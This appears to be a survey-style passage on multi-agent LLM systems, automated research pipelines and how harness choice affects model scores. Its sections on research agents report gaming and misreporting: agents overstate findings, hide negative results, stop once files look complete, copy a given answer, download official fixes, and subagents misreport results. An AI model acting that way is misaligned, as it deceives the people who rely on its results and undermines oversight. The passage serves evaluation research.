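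The two approaches also failed on different questions. Of 1,175 questions given to Gemini 2.5 Flash with a 1,000-token limit, only the single agent got 124 right, only the sequential team got 72 right, and both got 265 right. A perfect judge choosing between the two answers would raise accuracy from the single agent's 33% to 39%. The team mentioned about twice as many people, places and other entities in its reasoning, which sometimes helped it find the answer but sometimes distracted it from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the team's reasoning contained the correct answer but its final response did not.

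This experiment covered only text questions without tools. The budgets were also upper limits, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash the single agent used about half as many thinking tokens as the team.

### Choosing the next agent during the run

The designers of these teams fixed the arrangement in advance. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?*, instead let research pipelines choose the next agent as the work went on. They took three existing systems and kept their models, agents and tools. First they added messages between agents. Then they let the agent that had just finished choose the next one, based on the files so far, open problems, past steps and the remaining budget. Finally, they gave each chosen agent a written contract and had a verifier check its output. The average scores on a benchmark of research tasks were:

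| Version | ARK | Agent Laboratory | EvoScientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original workflow | 16.7 | 5.5 | 16.0 |
| With messages | 17.4 | 9.6 | 12.1 |
| With the next agent chosen during the run | 18.4 | 12.1 | 18.5 |
| With contracts and checks as well | 18.0 | 9.9 | 16.0 |

Choosing the next agent during the run gave the best average in all three systems. But Liu and colleagues ran each version only once per task, on five tasks for ARK and ten for each of the others. One physics task, where the score rose from 0 to 24.6, accounts for more than a third of Agent Laboratory's gain over its original workflow. Choosing agents this way lowered the estimated cost per task from $7.09 to $4.33 for Agent Laboratory but raised it from $15.44 to $50.40 for EvoScientist.

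In one EvoScientist run, a reviewing agent found that the report was only 39 bytes long, although the code and figures already existed. The system then chose a debugging agent, which wrote a report of about 22 kilobytes. A fixed workflow might have moved on without the report.

This verifier could not block anything. It only passed its verdict to the next agent as advice, which used part of the budget, so the lower scores with contracts and checks are not evidence against gates. In another EvoScientist run, a reviewer found that the report gave a standard error of 0.011 when the data gave 0.015. The planning agent proposed a fix, but the system kept calling the planner until the run reached its limit, and no agent changed the code. On five tasks from a second benchmark, the version with contracts and checks had the largest average gain, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

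A higher score did not always reflect better research. On one life-science task, Agent Laboratory analyzed ten synthetic patients instead of the seven in the data it had received. It scored 6.9, compared with 1.3 for the original workflow.

### How costs grow with team size

If every agent can talk to every other, a team of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)/2$ possible links, which is 28 for eight agents and 496 for 32. If one agent coordinates and the others talk only to it, there are $n-1$ links, which is 7 for eight agents and 31 for 32. These counts show only how quickly the opportunities for communication grow. How much the agents actually communicate depends on the number and length of their messages.

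Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 on eight web-development tasks, such as building an online shop. The title refers to Frederick Brooks's book on software projects, known for the idea that adding people can slow a project down. The number of tokens per agent fell until the team reached six to eight agents, then rose. The total number of tokens rose throughout.

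Wu and colleagues call the team size with the fewest tokens per agent optimal, but that team doesn't use the fewest tokens in total and isn't necessarily the best. If four agents use 80,000 tokens and eight use 120,000, tokens per agent fall from 20,000 to 15,000 while the total rises by half. Adding an agent that did almost nothing would also lower the average. This part of the study didn't measure software quality, so it can't show whether the larger teams were worth the extra tokens.

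In a separate test on five tasks, Wu and colleagues did measure how much of the required functionality worked. Their team of agents, which has specialized roles and a central coordinator, completed 84%, while MetaGPT, an older framework with fixed roles, completed 51%, but their team used four times as many tokens. In the comparison with Claude Code, the single-agent baseline, their team completed 85.7% and Claude Code completed 82.0%. Both used about the same number of tokens, but the team took a third longer.

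Kim and colleagues also tested teams of one to nine agents on the web-browsing benchmark, using two Gemini models. The weaker model did best with seven agents. With the stronger model, a centralized team improved little beyond five agents.

### What developers report from production

Developers of production systems have argued both for and against teams. Anthropic uses a lead agent and parallel searchers for research questions, which are easy to divide. According to ZenML's case study of the system, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 searchers led by Claude Opus 4 beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests. Differences in token use explained 80% of the variance in performance. *Learnings from Building Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a reader's notes on Anthropic's account, reports that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times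 as many.

The team therefore used almost four times as many tokens as a single agent, so their budgets were not equal. Suppose a single agent costs $1 per task and solves 30% of tasks. With Anthropic's ratios, and the same price for every token, a team would cost $3.75 per task and solve 57%. Over a hundred tasks, the team would solve 27 more for an extra $275, or about $10 per additional task solved. That could be worth paying for a difficult legal question but not for a routine search. If there is a reliable test for correct answers, a single agent could instead try each task three times for $3 and solve 66%, provided that the attempts succeed or fail independently.

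Anthropic made its stronger model the lead agent, but the evidence on which model should coordinate is thin. In small web-browsing tests by Kim and colleagues, centralized teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers scored 2 to 5 points higher than the reverse in all three model families. With about 100 tasks per test, differences of that size could be due to chance.

The best-known case against teams of agents is *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Yan argued that agents should share their context because every action involves implicit decisions. If two agents write parts of the same program in parallel, they may make incompatible choices about style or unusual inputs, even when each part works on its own.

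By April 2026 Cognition was using teams of agents itself. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes a narrower pattern that works, in which several agents contribute ideas or criticism but only one writes. Yan still saw little real use of swarms in which many agents write at once. ZenML's summary of Cognition's results describes a review agent that finds an average of two bugs in each proposed code change, 58% of them severe. It also describes manager agents that lead teams through week-long tasks, although training models to delegate and communicate well remains difficult.

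Parallel writing can work when the parts don't depend on each other. Cognition lets one Devin split a large code revision into independent batches, start another Devin for each batch, and collect the results. Whether the parts depend on each other also separated financial analysis from Minecraft planning in the study by Kim and colleagues. Results can be poor when agents have to work closely together. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on code did worse than one alone.

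More capable models do not always cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, told eight models to maximize their group's revenue in a setting where helping others carried no penalty. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers then automated one side of the communication to distinguish a lack of skill from a failure to cooperate, and found that several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of the models that lacked skill, and small rewards for sharing helped those that had withheld information.

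## Conflicting objectives in automated research

Research pipelines use the same arrangements, from single agents to teams with an orchestrator, but are built to find something nobody knows yet. Designers can't compare the final result with a correct answer, so they give each stage a check that is easier to apply.

### What The AI Scientist passes on and selects for

The AI Scientist, which Yamada and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026, has two versions. One extends code that a person supplies, and the other writes its own from scratch. Both start with an idea. In the first version, the idea is a record with a title, a hypothesis, an experiment plan, and the model's own scores, from 1 to 10, for the idea's interest, novelty and feasibility. In the second, the idea resembles a paper's abstract, with a problem, a proposed method and the expected outcome.

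The experiment stage of the from-scratch version keeps a much fuller record of each experiment: the script, the plan in words, the running time, the results, the plots, and comments from two models, one on the code and one on the plots. The automated reviewer reads the finished PDF and has no logs to compare it with, so it may not detect errors in how the manuscript describes an experiment.

| Stage | What it passes on | What lets the work move on |
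|---|---|---|
| Idea | Hypothesis and plan | No close match in a database of publications |
| First version | Working code | One successful run |
| Tuning | Tuned code | Stable training and successful runs on at least two datasets |
| Main experiments | The most promising version, with results and plots | The computing budget runs out |
| Ablations | Further results and plots | The computing budget runs out |
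| Paper | A PDF | Several rounds of revision, with checks of formatting and figures |
| Review | Accept or reject | A combined judgment from five automated reviews |

During the experiments, a model chooses which version to develop further based on factors such as performance, the course of training and the quality of the plots. The system marks an experiment as faulty if its code crashes or its plots have problems such as missing legends. These criteria don't include whether the experiment tests the hypothesis. Repeat runs and ablations can expose a chance result, but a repeatable experiment can still answer the wrong question.

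Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a conference workshop. They filtered the output by hand at every stage, checking among other things that the code correctly implemented the idea. One paper, which reported a negative result, scored an average of 6.33 out of 10 and would very probably have been accepted at the workshop, which takes 70% of submissions. This shows that the pipeline can produce such a paper, but not how often it does so without human selection.

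The automated reviewer is also more lenient than its accuracy suggests. On conference papers from 2025, which its model could not have seen in training, it had a balanced accuracy of 66%, the same as human reviewers in an earlier experiment. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers.

### A paper that claimed to save energy

Objective drift occurs when another goal gradually replaces the stated one as work moves through the stages. The best-known example in automated research comes from *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025), an independent test of the version that extends existing code. The researchers asked the AI Scientist for ways to reduce the carbon footprint of recommender systems, and gave it two starting ideas and a program that trained a simple recommendation algorithm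 on film ratings. The program scored the algorithm by its root-mean-square error (RMSE), which measures how far its predictions are from people's actual ratings.

The AI Scientist added ten ideas of its own. Seven of the twelve resulting experiments ran, and it wrote a paper about each. In one paper, it claimed to have developed an energy-efficient algorithm. RMSE had improved and training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, but memory use had increased. The AI Scientist did not discuss this increase or test whether the one-second saving, less than 1%, was more than chance.

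The pipeline kept its goal to the end, since the paper still claimed efficiency. But it had no condition that could prove the claim false, such as a requirement that energy use fall by at least 10% over several runs without a loss of accuracy. The writing stage could therefore present any favorable number as support.

The built-in metric could not supply this condition because it measured only accuracy. Beel and colleagues had written that part of the program themselves, so their set-up is partly to blame. The AI Scientist could have added an energy measurement, but it tended to make only small changes. Its first round of edits made the program only 8% longer on average.

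The reviewer rejected all seven papers, including this one, but it missed the flawed results. One of its common objections was that the experiments used a single small dataset. A researcher who acted on that objection would have added datasets and kept the efficiency claim. The reviewer's rejections also carried little information. When Beel and colleagues gave it ten human-written papers, half of which a conference had accepted, it rejected nine. The only paper it accepted was one the human reviewers had rejected.

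Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, explain the case in three steps: the plan simplifies the goal, the evaluation follows the simpler metric, and the review checks whether the paper is consistent with itself. This explanation fits the original account, but some of their details differ from it. They describe the task as neural network training and blame the system's inability to remember a limit on computation. In the original account, the algorithm was a simple recommender, and the final paper still mentioned the goal, so better memory would not have helped unless it also held a measurable requirement.

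In a second experiment, the code did omit a requirement of the plan. The experiment concerned cross-validation, which estimates accuracy by splitting the data several times, and tested a version that needs less computation. The plan was to try two, three, four and five splits, but the code always used two and never reran the standard method for comparison. The new version then appeared to perform better than the standard method, which by design it can at best match.

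Beel and colleagues used GPT-4o, one dataset and one research field, so their failure rates say little about current systems.

### Following each claim through a project

*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on complete projects. Its main task came from a published paper on decoding movement from brain recordings, which is difficult because the recorded neurons change from one session to the next. A successful project should establish ten claims derived from that paper, four about what the method must do and six about what the experiments must show. Each claim has a fixed success criterion, such as higher accuracy than every baseline for all three subjects.

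Nine systems each ran the project twice, and two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, judged every run. On a scale from 0 to 100, the systems averaged 60.9 for design and planning, 42.2 for carrying out the experiments, and 45.7 for analysis and writing. Every system scored lower on execution than on planning. The stages have different scoring guides, though, so it may be easier to earn points for a literature review than for a result.

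A second comparison avoids this problem by using the same scoring guide throughout. Jiang and colleagues reran three of the systems one stage at a time, giving each stage correct inputs based on the published paper. Execution scores rose by 19.5 points for Codex with GPT-5.5, 31.4 for Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and 18.9 for Kimi Code with K3. The number of claims that met their criteria rose from 5 of 30 to 22 of 30 in the first run, according to Claude Opus 5.

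Most of the improvement came from better evidence for the claims, not from more reliable code. The systems could carry out suitable experiments but often did not plan them. However, the correct inputs also included the ten claims and their success criteria. In a complete run, a system had to write its own claims, so some of the improvement came from knowing what the judge would look for.

That difference also affects the comparison between what the systems reported and what they achieved. The table gives the results of the first run:

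| System | Claims reported as established | Met, according to Claude Opus 5 | Met, according to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| ARIS (GPT-5.5) | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Orchestra (GPT-5.5) | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Kimi Code with K3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepScientist (GPT-5.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
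| AutoResearchClaw (GPT-5.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5 counted 14 of 90 claims as met, and GPT-6 Astra counted 5. In the second run, they counted 16 and 9. All four counts are low, but the judges disagreed, so no single count is exact.

GPT-5.6 Sol's claims show two reasons why reported and confirmed successes differed. Some of its experiments were narrower than required. For example, it tested the decoder with 70% of the neurons, while the criterion called for 20%. The system had no access to that figure, so its report may have been accurate for its own version of the claim. Other results were poor regardless of the criterion. On one of the three subjects, the decoder did worse than a baseline the system itself had chosen.

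More attempts rarely turned a failed claim into a successful one. Over six attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol raised its main accuracy score on one subject from 0.49 to 0.54 but never met the criterion, which covered all three subjects. DeepScientist made 34 attempts and met no criterion.

The scores are also internally inconsistent. In the second run, Claude Opus 5 gave Codex with GPT-6 Astra full marks for completing all ten claims but counted only three as meeting their criteria, which the scoring guide requires for full marks. These generous marks raised the execution average, so they can't explain why execution scored lower than planning.

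#### When the required files become the goal

In trial runs before the main test, the condition for finishing conflicted more directly with the research goal. Some systems stopped after using about 1% of their time, as soon as their files had the required form, without having done the research. Jiang and colleagues added an instruction to keep working on each unmet claim until it succeeded or 90% of the budget was gone. Even so, Codex with GPT-5.5 finished its first scored run after 18 minutes of a possible 72 hours.

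Some systems also narrowed their claims when writing them, which made success easier. The final instructions therefore required at least two claims about the method and four about the results, including comparisons with named baselines. Such a requirement limits how far a planning stage can lower its own standard, but it can't guarantee the claims are the right ones.

#### Bare and research-specific harnesses

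Four of the systems extend a general model for research. ARIS and Orchestra add research skills to Codex, while DeepScientist and AutoResearchClaw (the 23-stage pipeline with stage contracts) organize the whole workflow. Jiang and colleagues compared them with Codex alone, first using GPT-5.5 on the brain-recording task and then using GPT-5.6 Sol on a second task, taken from a paper on time-series forecasting.

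| Harness | Brain recordings, overall score | Forecasting, overall score | Forecasting, claims met (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | 45.0 | 75.6 | 11 |
| ARIS | 43.0 | 55.9 | 0 |
| Orchestra | 39.2 | 79.1 | 8 |
| DeepScientist | 37.3 | 38.0 | 4 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 21.4 | 22.9 | 0 |

None of the additions reliably helped. AutoResearchClaw scored low on the first task mostly because of software failures. It stopped at the same stage in both runs, once because of a missing import and once because it misidentified the dataset. The comparison also slightly favors Codex because Jiang and colleagues improved the instructions for general harnesses after the trial runs, and the two systems with their own workflows did not receive all of these changes.

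Two tasks are too few to rank the harnesses, and the forecasting scores in the table come from one run and one judge. On the forecasting task, Codex met all 11 criteria with GPT-5.6 Sol and none with GPT-6 Astra, although GPT-6 Astra had scored higher on the brain recordings. Such a large difference suggests that chance, or the judge's reading of one key requirement, can affect scores more than the choice of harness does.

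### Failure patterns in 800 runs

AutoResearchEval, a benchmark by Fei and colleagues, covers 100 tasks from seven fields. Eight combinations of model and harness each attempted every task once, giving 800 runs. Experts read a sample of complete runs and sorted what went wrong into 45 failure patterns. An AI judge with access to the code, data and logs then labelled every run. On 50 runs that the experts had also labelled, the judge found 81% of the failures they had marked, and 85% of its labels were correct.

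The judge found about 16 patterns per run. These are some of the most common:

| Failure pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent finds a serious flaw in its own work but does not fix it | 82.5% |
| It overstates the findings and hides negative results | 78.1% |
| Its conclusion does not follow from the experiment | 77.5% |
| Its code differs from the method it describes | 72.1% |
| Its validation is circular or relies on a shortcut | 69.0% |
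| Its metric does not fit the research goal | 68.1% |
| Its experiment does not test its hypothesis | 52.5% |

Crashes and other engineering faults made up only 7.9% of the failures, so most of the failed runs would have passed a check that only tested whether the code worked.

The figure for mismatched metrics may be too high. In Fei and colleagues' example, the agent studied how small businesses use digital technology and measured the gaps between firms of different sizes. The judge marked this as a failure because the original paper had measured prediction error. But the task description did not include the original method or metric, so the agent's choice may have been a reasonable reading of an open-ended question.

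In a clearer case, an agent compared a simple model for forecasting energy demand with a neural network and found that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. The neural network had barely learned anything, so the comparison meant little. The agent called the main finding "uninterpretable" in its review of its own paper, but nothing required it to act on that review. It left the 22.4% figure in the opening of the abstract and did not retrain the network or add a better baseline, though it could have done either.

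This kind of conflict can occur even when the target is numerical. In one task, an agent had to develop a method that learns to solve differential equations from examples. The instructions also gave the solution to one equation, $\sin(\pi x)$. The agent submitted this formula without reading the training data and got an error close to zero.

In another task, the score was the average over six problems. After four attempts, the agent was ahead of the human reference on four problems, but a score of −12.1 on another had pulled the average down to −2.03. The agent correctly identified this problem as the most important and tried once more to solve it. It then spent its remaining effort on a problem where it was already ahead, and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79. This improved the average by 0.07, whereas halving the deficit on the worst problem would have improved it by about 1.

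In contrast, the judge found only one case of review-score hacking in 800 runs, and that case was borderline. Agents had little reason to hack the scores, because each agent reviewed its own report and no later stage used the scores to select papers. We therefore cannot infer from this result what happens in a loop that revises a paper until a reviewer's score rises, as in the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues.

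#### Does the deficit lie in the model?

Fei and colleagues attribute most of these patterns to a failure to habitually check work and act on the findings. They attribute this failure to the model rather than the harness, but they did not run any model under several harnesses, which they describe as a way to separate the two causes. Six of the eight combinations used Claude Code, with two Anthropic models and one each from the Qwen, GLM, MiniMax and DeepSeek families. The other two paired Codex with GPT-5-mini and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

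The six models under Claude Code shared the same harness, so if a failure rate differs between them, the model is the likely cause. The judge found invented results in 3 runs each for Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but in 36 for Qwen3.7-Max. The most common failures varied much less. A failure that is equally common with all six models could come from a weakness they share, the harness, the instructions or the lack of any outside check.

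The lack of an outside check is a plausible cause of the most common failure, since all eight systems let an agent finish without fixing the flaws it had found. Fei and colleagues suggest that a harness could block a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. They think this would not work when an agent never considers a second hypothesis, because the run would then contain nothing to compare. Testing whether the missing check causes the failure would require running the same model with and without such a gate, which Fei and colleagues did not do.

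### Open questions judged by experts

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) replaced the automated judge with people who knew the question well. In case studies from July 2026, they gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how language models take on different personas, and the other was how to detect when new data in a table differs from the data a model has already been given. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

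The experts rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing their computing environment and running hundreds of experiments. The experts found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ideas. The agents went wrong in choosing data and experiments, and in what they did when an idea failed.

Both agents gave up too early on their more ambitious ideas. The agent with the persona question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests, and then argued that no good method of that kind existed. One of the experts called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

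A separate AI reviewer read each of the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Many of its objections matched those of the human experts. The agents usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims, which can answer an objection with little work but leaves the research as weak as before. They also gave too much weight to one external review tool that was more generous than the others.

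The AI reviews may have been accurate, but two bad papers aren't enough to show that. A reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate, and the one that Beel and colleagues tested rejected nearly everything.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with attractive claims but dropped them when the evidence was weak, whereas Fei and colleagues often found overstatement. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. Asking a reviewer a specific question, such as whether a number matches the logs, apparently worked better than asking for a general judgment of the paper.

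To check whether the harness had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one study with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent found a better dataset and spent its whole budget in about two days, whereas the first two agents had spent less than half of theirs. Most of the same problems still appeared, so they were not limited to one system. But the repeat changed both the model and the harness, so it can't separate their effects either.

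The study is small, and the experts knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit something, which may have pushed them toward a weak negative result. But some of the papers' weaknesses are visible without expert judgment. Both exceeded the conference's page limit, and the one on personas had no figures in its main text.

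### What an exact checker changes

Agents have done much better in research where a program can verify the result completely. In December 2026, for example, Google DeepMind's agents produced new results in number theory, and a computer checked the main theorems.

A proof checker takes a theorem and its proof, both written in a formal language, and accepts the proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. The local objective of the agent that writes the proof is to pass this check. If the checker is sound, passing means that the theorem is true, so the agent can't meet its objective with a wrong proof.

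An exact proof checker removes the danger of searching for a long time. If a reviewer wrongly accepts 5% of false findings, a pipeline that submits 100 false findings has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one accepted. With an exact checker, the chance stays at zero however many proofs the agents try, so they can search for as long as the budget allows.

Most benchmarks check only the final answer, but a proof checker also checks the argument. The agent that copied $\sin(\pi x)$ from its instructions gave the right answer without learning anything from the data. An agent can't take an equivalent shortcut with a proof, because the derivation is what it has to produce. Fei and colleagues found that 43.8% of their runs had reached a result for the wrong reasons, which scoring only the final answer could not have revealed.

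Formal proofs also make handoffs between agents safer. In the pipelines described above, an agent that receives a finding has to know how reliable it is and what conditions it depends on. A formally proved lemma states all its conditions, and the next agent can use it without repeating the work or trusting its author. If a proof fails, the checker identifies the step it could not accept, so the feedback goes to the right place.

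The proof checker can't verify that the formal theorem means what the mathematician intended. If someone mistakenly defines a class of objects that has no members, any statement about all its members is true, and the checker will accept a proof of it. A person has to read the definitions, but they are usually much shorter than the proof. People also have to decide which theorems are worth proving.

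Empirical research has no complete check of this kind, because no program can prove from the logs that a new training method caused a gain and will cause one elsewhere. But parts of a project allow exact checks. A few lines of code could have shown that the cross-validation experiment never used three, four or five splits, or that memory use had risen in the experiment that claimed to save energy. Deciding whether one second of training time was worth the extra memory would still have required judgment.

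## Whether system design or the model determines performance

A developer whose pipeline does badly can replace the model or redesign the system around it. Tests of research agents suggest that the model matters a great deal. In ResearchFlow-Eval, Codex's score on the brain-recording project rose from 45.0 to 70.6 when a newer model replaced GPT-5.5. Fei and colleagues also blamed the model for most of the failures in AutoResearchEval, though they never ran one model in several harnesses. Other researchers hold that design matters more, which can mean three different things:

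| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Scores vary more with the harness than with the model | Changing the model moves scores further in tests that vary both |
| Better models will not remove the failures | The failures disappear when a newer model runs in the same system |
| The harness changes which model looks best | The models finish in the same order in every harness |

Any of these could be true without the others. Most of the evidence concerns harnesses. The choice between one agent and a team is also part of the design, and it helped or harmed performance depending on the task.

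### Dividing the variation in scores

Suppose three models each run in two harnesses:

| Model | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| B | 70 | 64 | 67 |
| C | 68 | 66 | 67 |

The four scores of models A and B average 61. Model A averages 55, 6 points below that, and model B averages 67, 6 points above. Harness 1 averages 60 and harness 2 averages 62, each 1 point from the overall average. If these effects added up, model A in harness 1 would score 61 − 6 − 1 = 54, but it scores 50. The 4-point difference is the interaction, the part of a score that depends on the particular pairing of model and harness.

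Squaring each effect and averaging gives 36 for the model, 1 for the harness and 16 for the interaction, or 68%, 2% and 30% of the variance. Although the harness accounts for only 2%, moving from harness 1 to harness 2 raises model A's score by 10 points and lowers model B's by 6. These opposite changes mostly cancel in the average.

The shares also depend on which models are tested. Models B and C have the same average, so if an experiment tests only those two, with the same harnesses as before, the model accounts for none of the variance, the harness for 80% and the interaction for 20%.

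Real scores also vary when nothing has changed. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, therefore write the score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on run $s$ as

$$y_{mhs} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mhs}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ the effect of the model, $\beta_h$ the effect of the harness, $\gamma_{mh}$ their interaction and $\varepsilon_{mhs}$ the variation between reruns. An experiment with one run per pairing can't distinguish $\varepsilon$ from $\gamma$.

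Some studies instead compare harness variance (how much one model's scores vary across harnesses) with model variance (how much scores in one harness vary across models). Wang and colleagues proved that the interaction between model and harness adds the same amount to the average of each variance, so which average is larger depends only on their separate effects.

### Large gaps with the same model

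The strongest claim for design is the "Binding Constraint Thesis" of Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. It holds that harness variance is often comparable to model variance or larger, provided that the tasks are long and the models are leading ones of similar ability. They collected cases in which a change of harness moved one model's score a long way:

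| Test | Model | Change of harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard harness (SEAL) to Claude Code | 45.9% to 55.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | SWE-agent to the developer's own harness | 58.6% to 72–75% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General-purpose harness to SWE-agent | 34% to 68% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | GPT-5.4 | Before and after automated tuning | 69.7% to 77.0% |
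| Agent tasks at the company Vercel | Not named | 15 tools cut to 2 | 80% to 100% |

On SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the standard harness, about half of what Claude Opus 4.5 gained from using Claude Code instead.

These cases show that the harness can matter, but not how much it usually matters, because people tend to report large gaps. The comparison on SWE-bench Pro also makes the harness look more important relative to the model, since its six models were chosen for being near the top. Some gaps reflect a poor connection between the harness and the benchmark more than a difference in harness quality. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a test in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

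Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the public results don't isolate causes, so they ran an experiment. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice in each of three harnesses. The minimal harness had no retries, no checks and no way to compress a long context. The improved harness added compression and retries, and the full harness also added self-checks and the ability to return to an earlier state.

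| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Harness variance was 7.8 times model variance. Dividing the variance in these scores as in the example above attributes about 88% to the harness, 3% to the model and 9% to their interaction (including rerun noise).

This is good evidence that retries and checks help; they added 8.5 to 13 points here. The ratio is less informative, because Zhang and colleagues picked models that were close together on a leaderboard and deliberately built harnesses that differed. The models were so close that chance could explain most of the difference between them. If a tenth of the tasks change outcome when a run is repeated, noise alone would produce a model variance of about 1.7 squared points, and the measured value was 2.4. Zhang and colleagues do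 not claim that their ratio is universal.

### Experiments with more models and more reruns

MedicalHarness tested a wider range of models in harnesses that people already use. It ran five open-weight models with 26 to 120 billion parameters in five harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code. Each combination of model and harness attempted each of 107 medical tasks three times. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12%, and differences between reruns for the remaining 18%.

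The shares varied by kind of task. On questions about long patient histories, the harness accounted for 25%, or 40% when the interaction is included. On workflows with many documents, where the agents rarely succeeded, reruns accounted for 40% and the model for 36%.

On calculations and patient histories, the harness affected scores mostly by changing whether the agent delivered an answer at all. When all the harnesses answered a question, their scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their answer rates differed by up to 0.54. With one model, the harness ZeroClaw hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 calculation attempts.

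A model may depend heavily on its harness even when the harness share is small. Wang and colleagues built a simple harness in which they could switch off one function at a time, and gave it a tight limit on input length. When they switched off summaries of earlier steps, the success rate of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on browser tasks fell from 0.44 to 0.05. But the harness share reflects only differences between harnesses, so summarizing would add nothing to it if every harness summarized equally well.

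*What Does a Harness Buy?* used reruns as the yardstick. Seven models attempted software repairs from SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median share of tasks that changed between success and failure was:

| What changed between two runs | Tasks with a different outcome |
|---|---|
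| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

On a larger set of 445 tasks, two harnesses running the same model scored within 5 points of each other in 8 of 12 comparisons. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, although Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

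A single run could easily have led to a different conclusion. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that disappeared when the researchers combined the runs. Cheating could also have distorted the comparison. In early runs with internet access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and blocked internet access.

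The harness had a larger effect on cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success. With Claude Opus 5.5, however, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. Sending less text with each step did not always save money. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent, the lightest harness, and 104 in Claude Code. Because each step resends the history, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens.

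### How the sample changes the answer

Much of the apparent contradiction between Zhang and colleagues' results and Wang and colleagues' results comes from what each group sampled. MedicalHarness shows the same reversal on a small scale. On its questions about patient histories, harness variance was 0.64 times model variance with all five models, but 1.45 times with only three of them.

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office, software and other work tasks. The variance shares change a great deal when one recalculates them from the published averages for different subsets:

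| Pairings included | Model | Harness | Interaction and rerun noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models, all seven harnesses | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without the two weakest models | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Also without the weakest harness | 44% | 5% | 51% |

Removing the weak models makes the harness look more important, and removing the weak harness reverses that. Which of the three rows is relevant depends on the options a company is considering. The last row applies to a company choosing among the best models and the best harnesses, and the first applies to one that might run a small model on its own computers.

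In extreme cases, the harness can determine most of a model's performance. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) is a harness for models small enough to run on a laptop. A Gemma model with about two billion parameters scored 0.821 in it and 0.271 in the best of three other harnesses. In those three, 53 of the model's 54 attempts stopped within two minutes, although the limit was at least ninety minutes. Mingbird doesn't let the model finish until its files pass a set of checks. Wang and Huang designed both the harness and the main test, but on separate tasks, disabling five of the six completion checks also lowered the score by 0.152.

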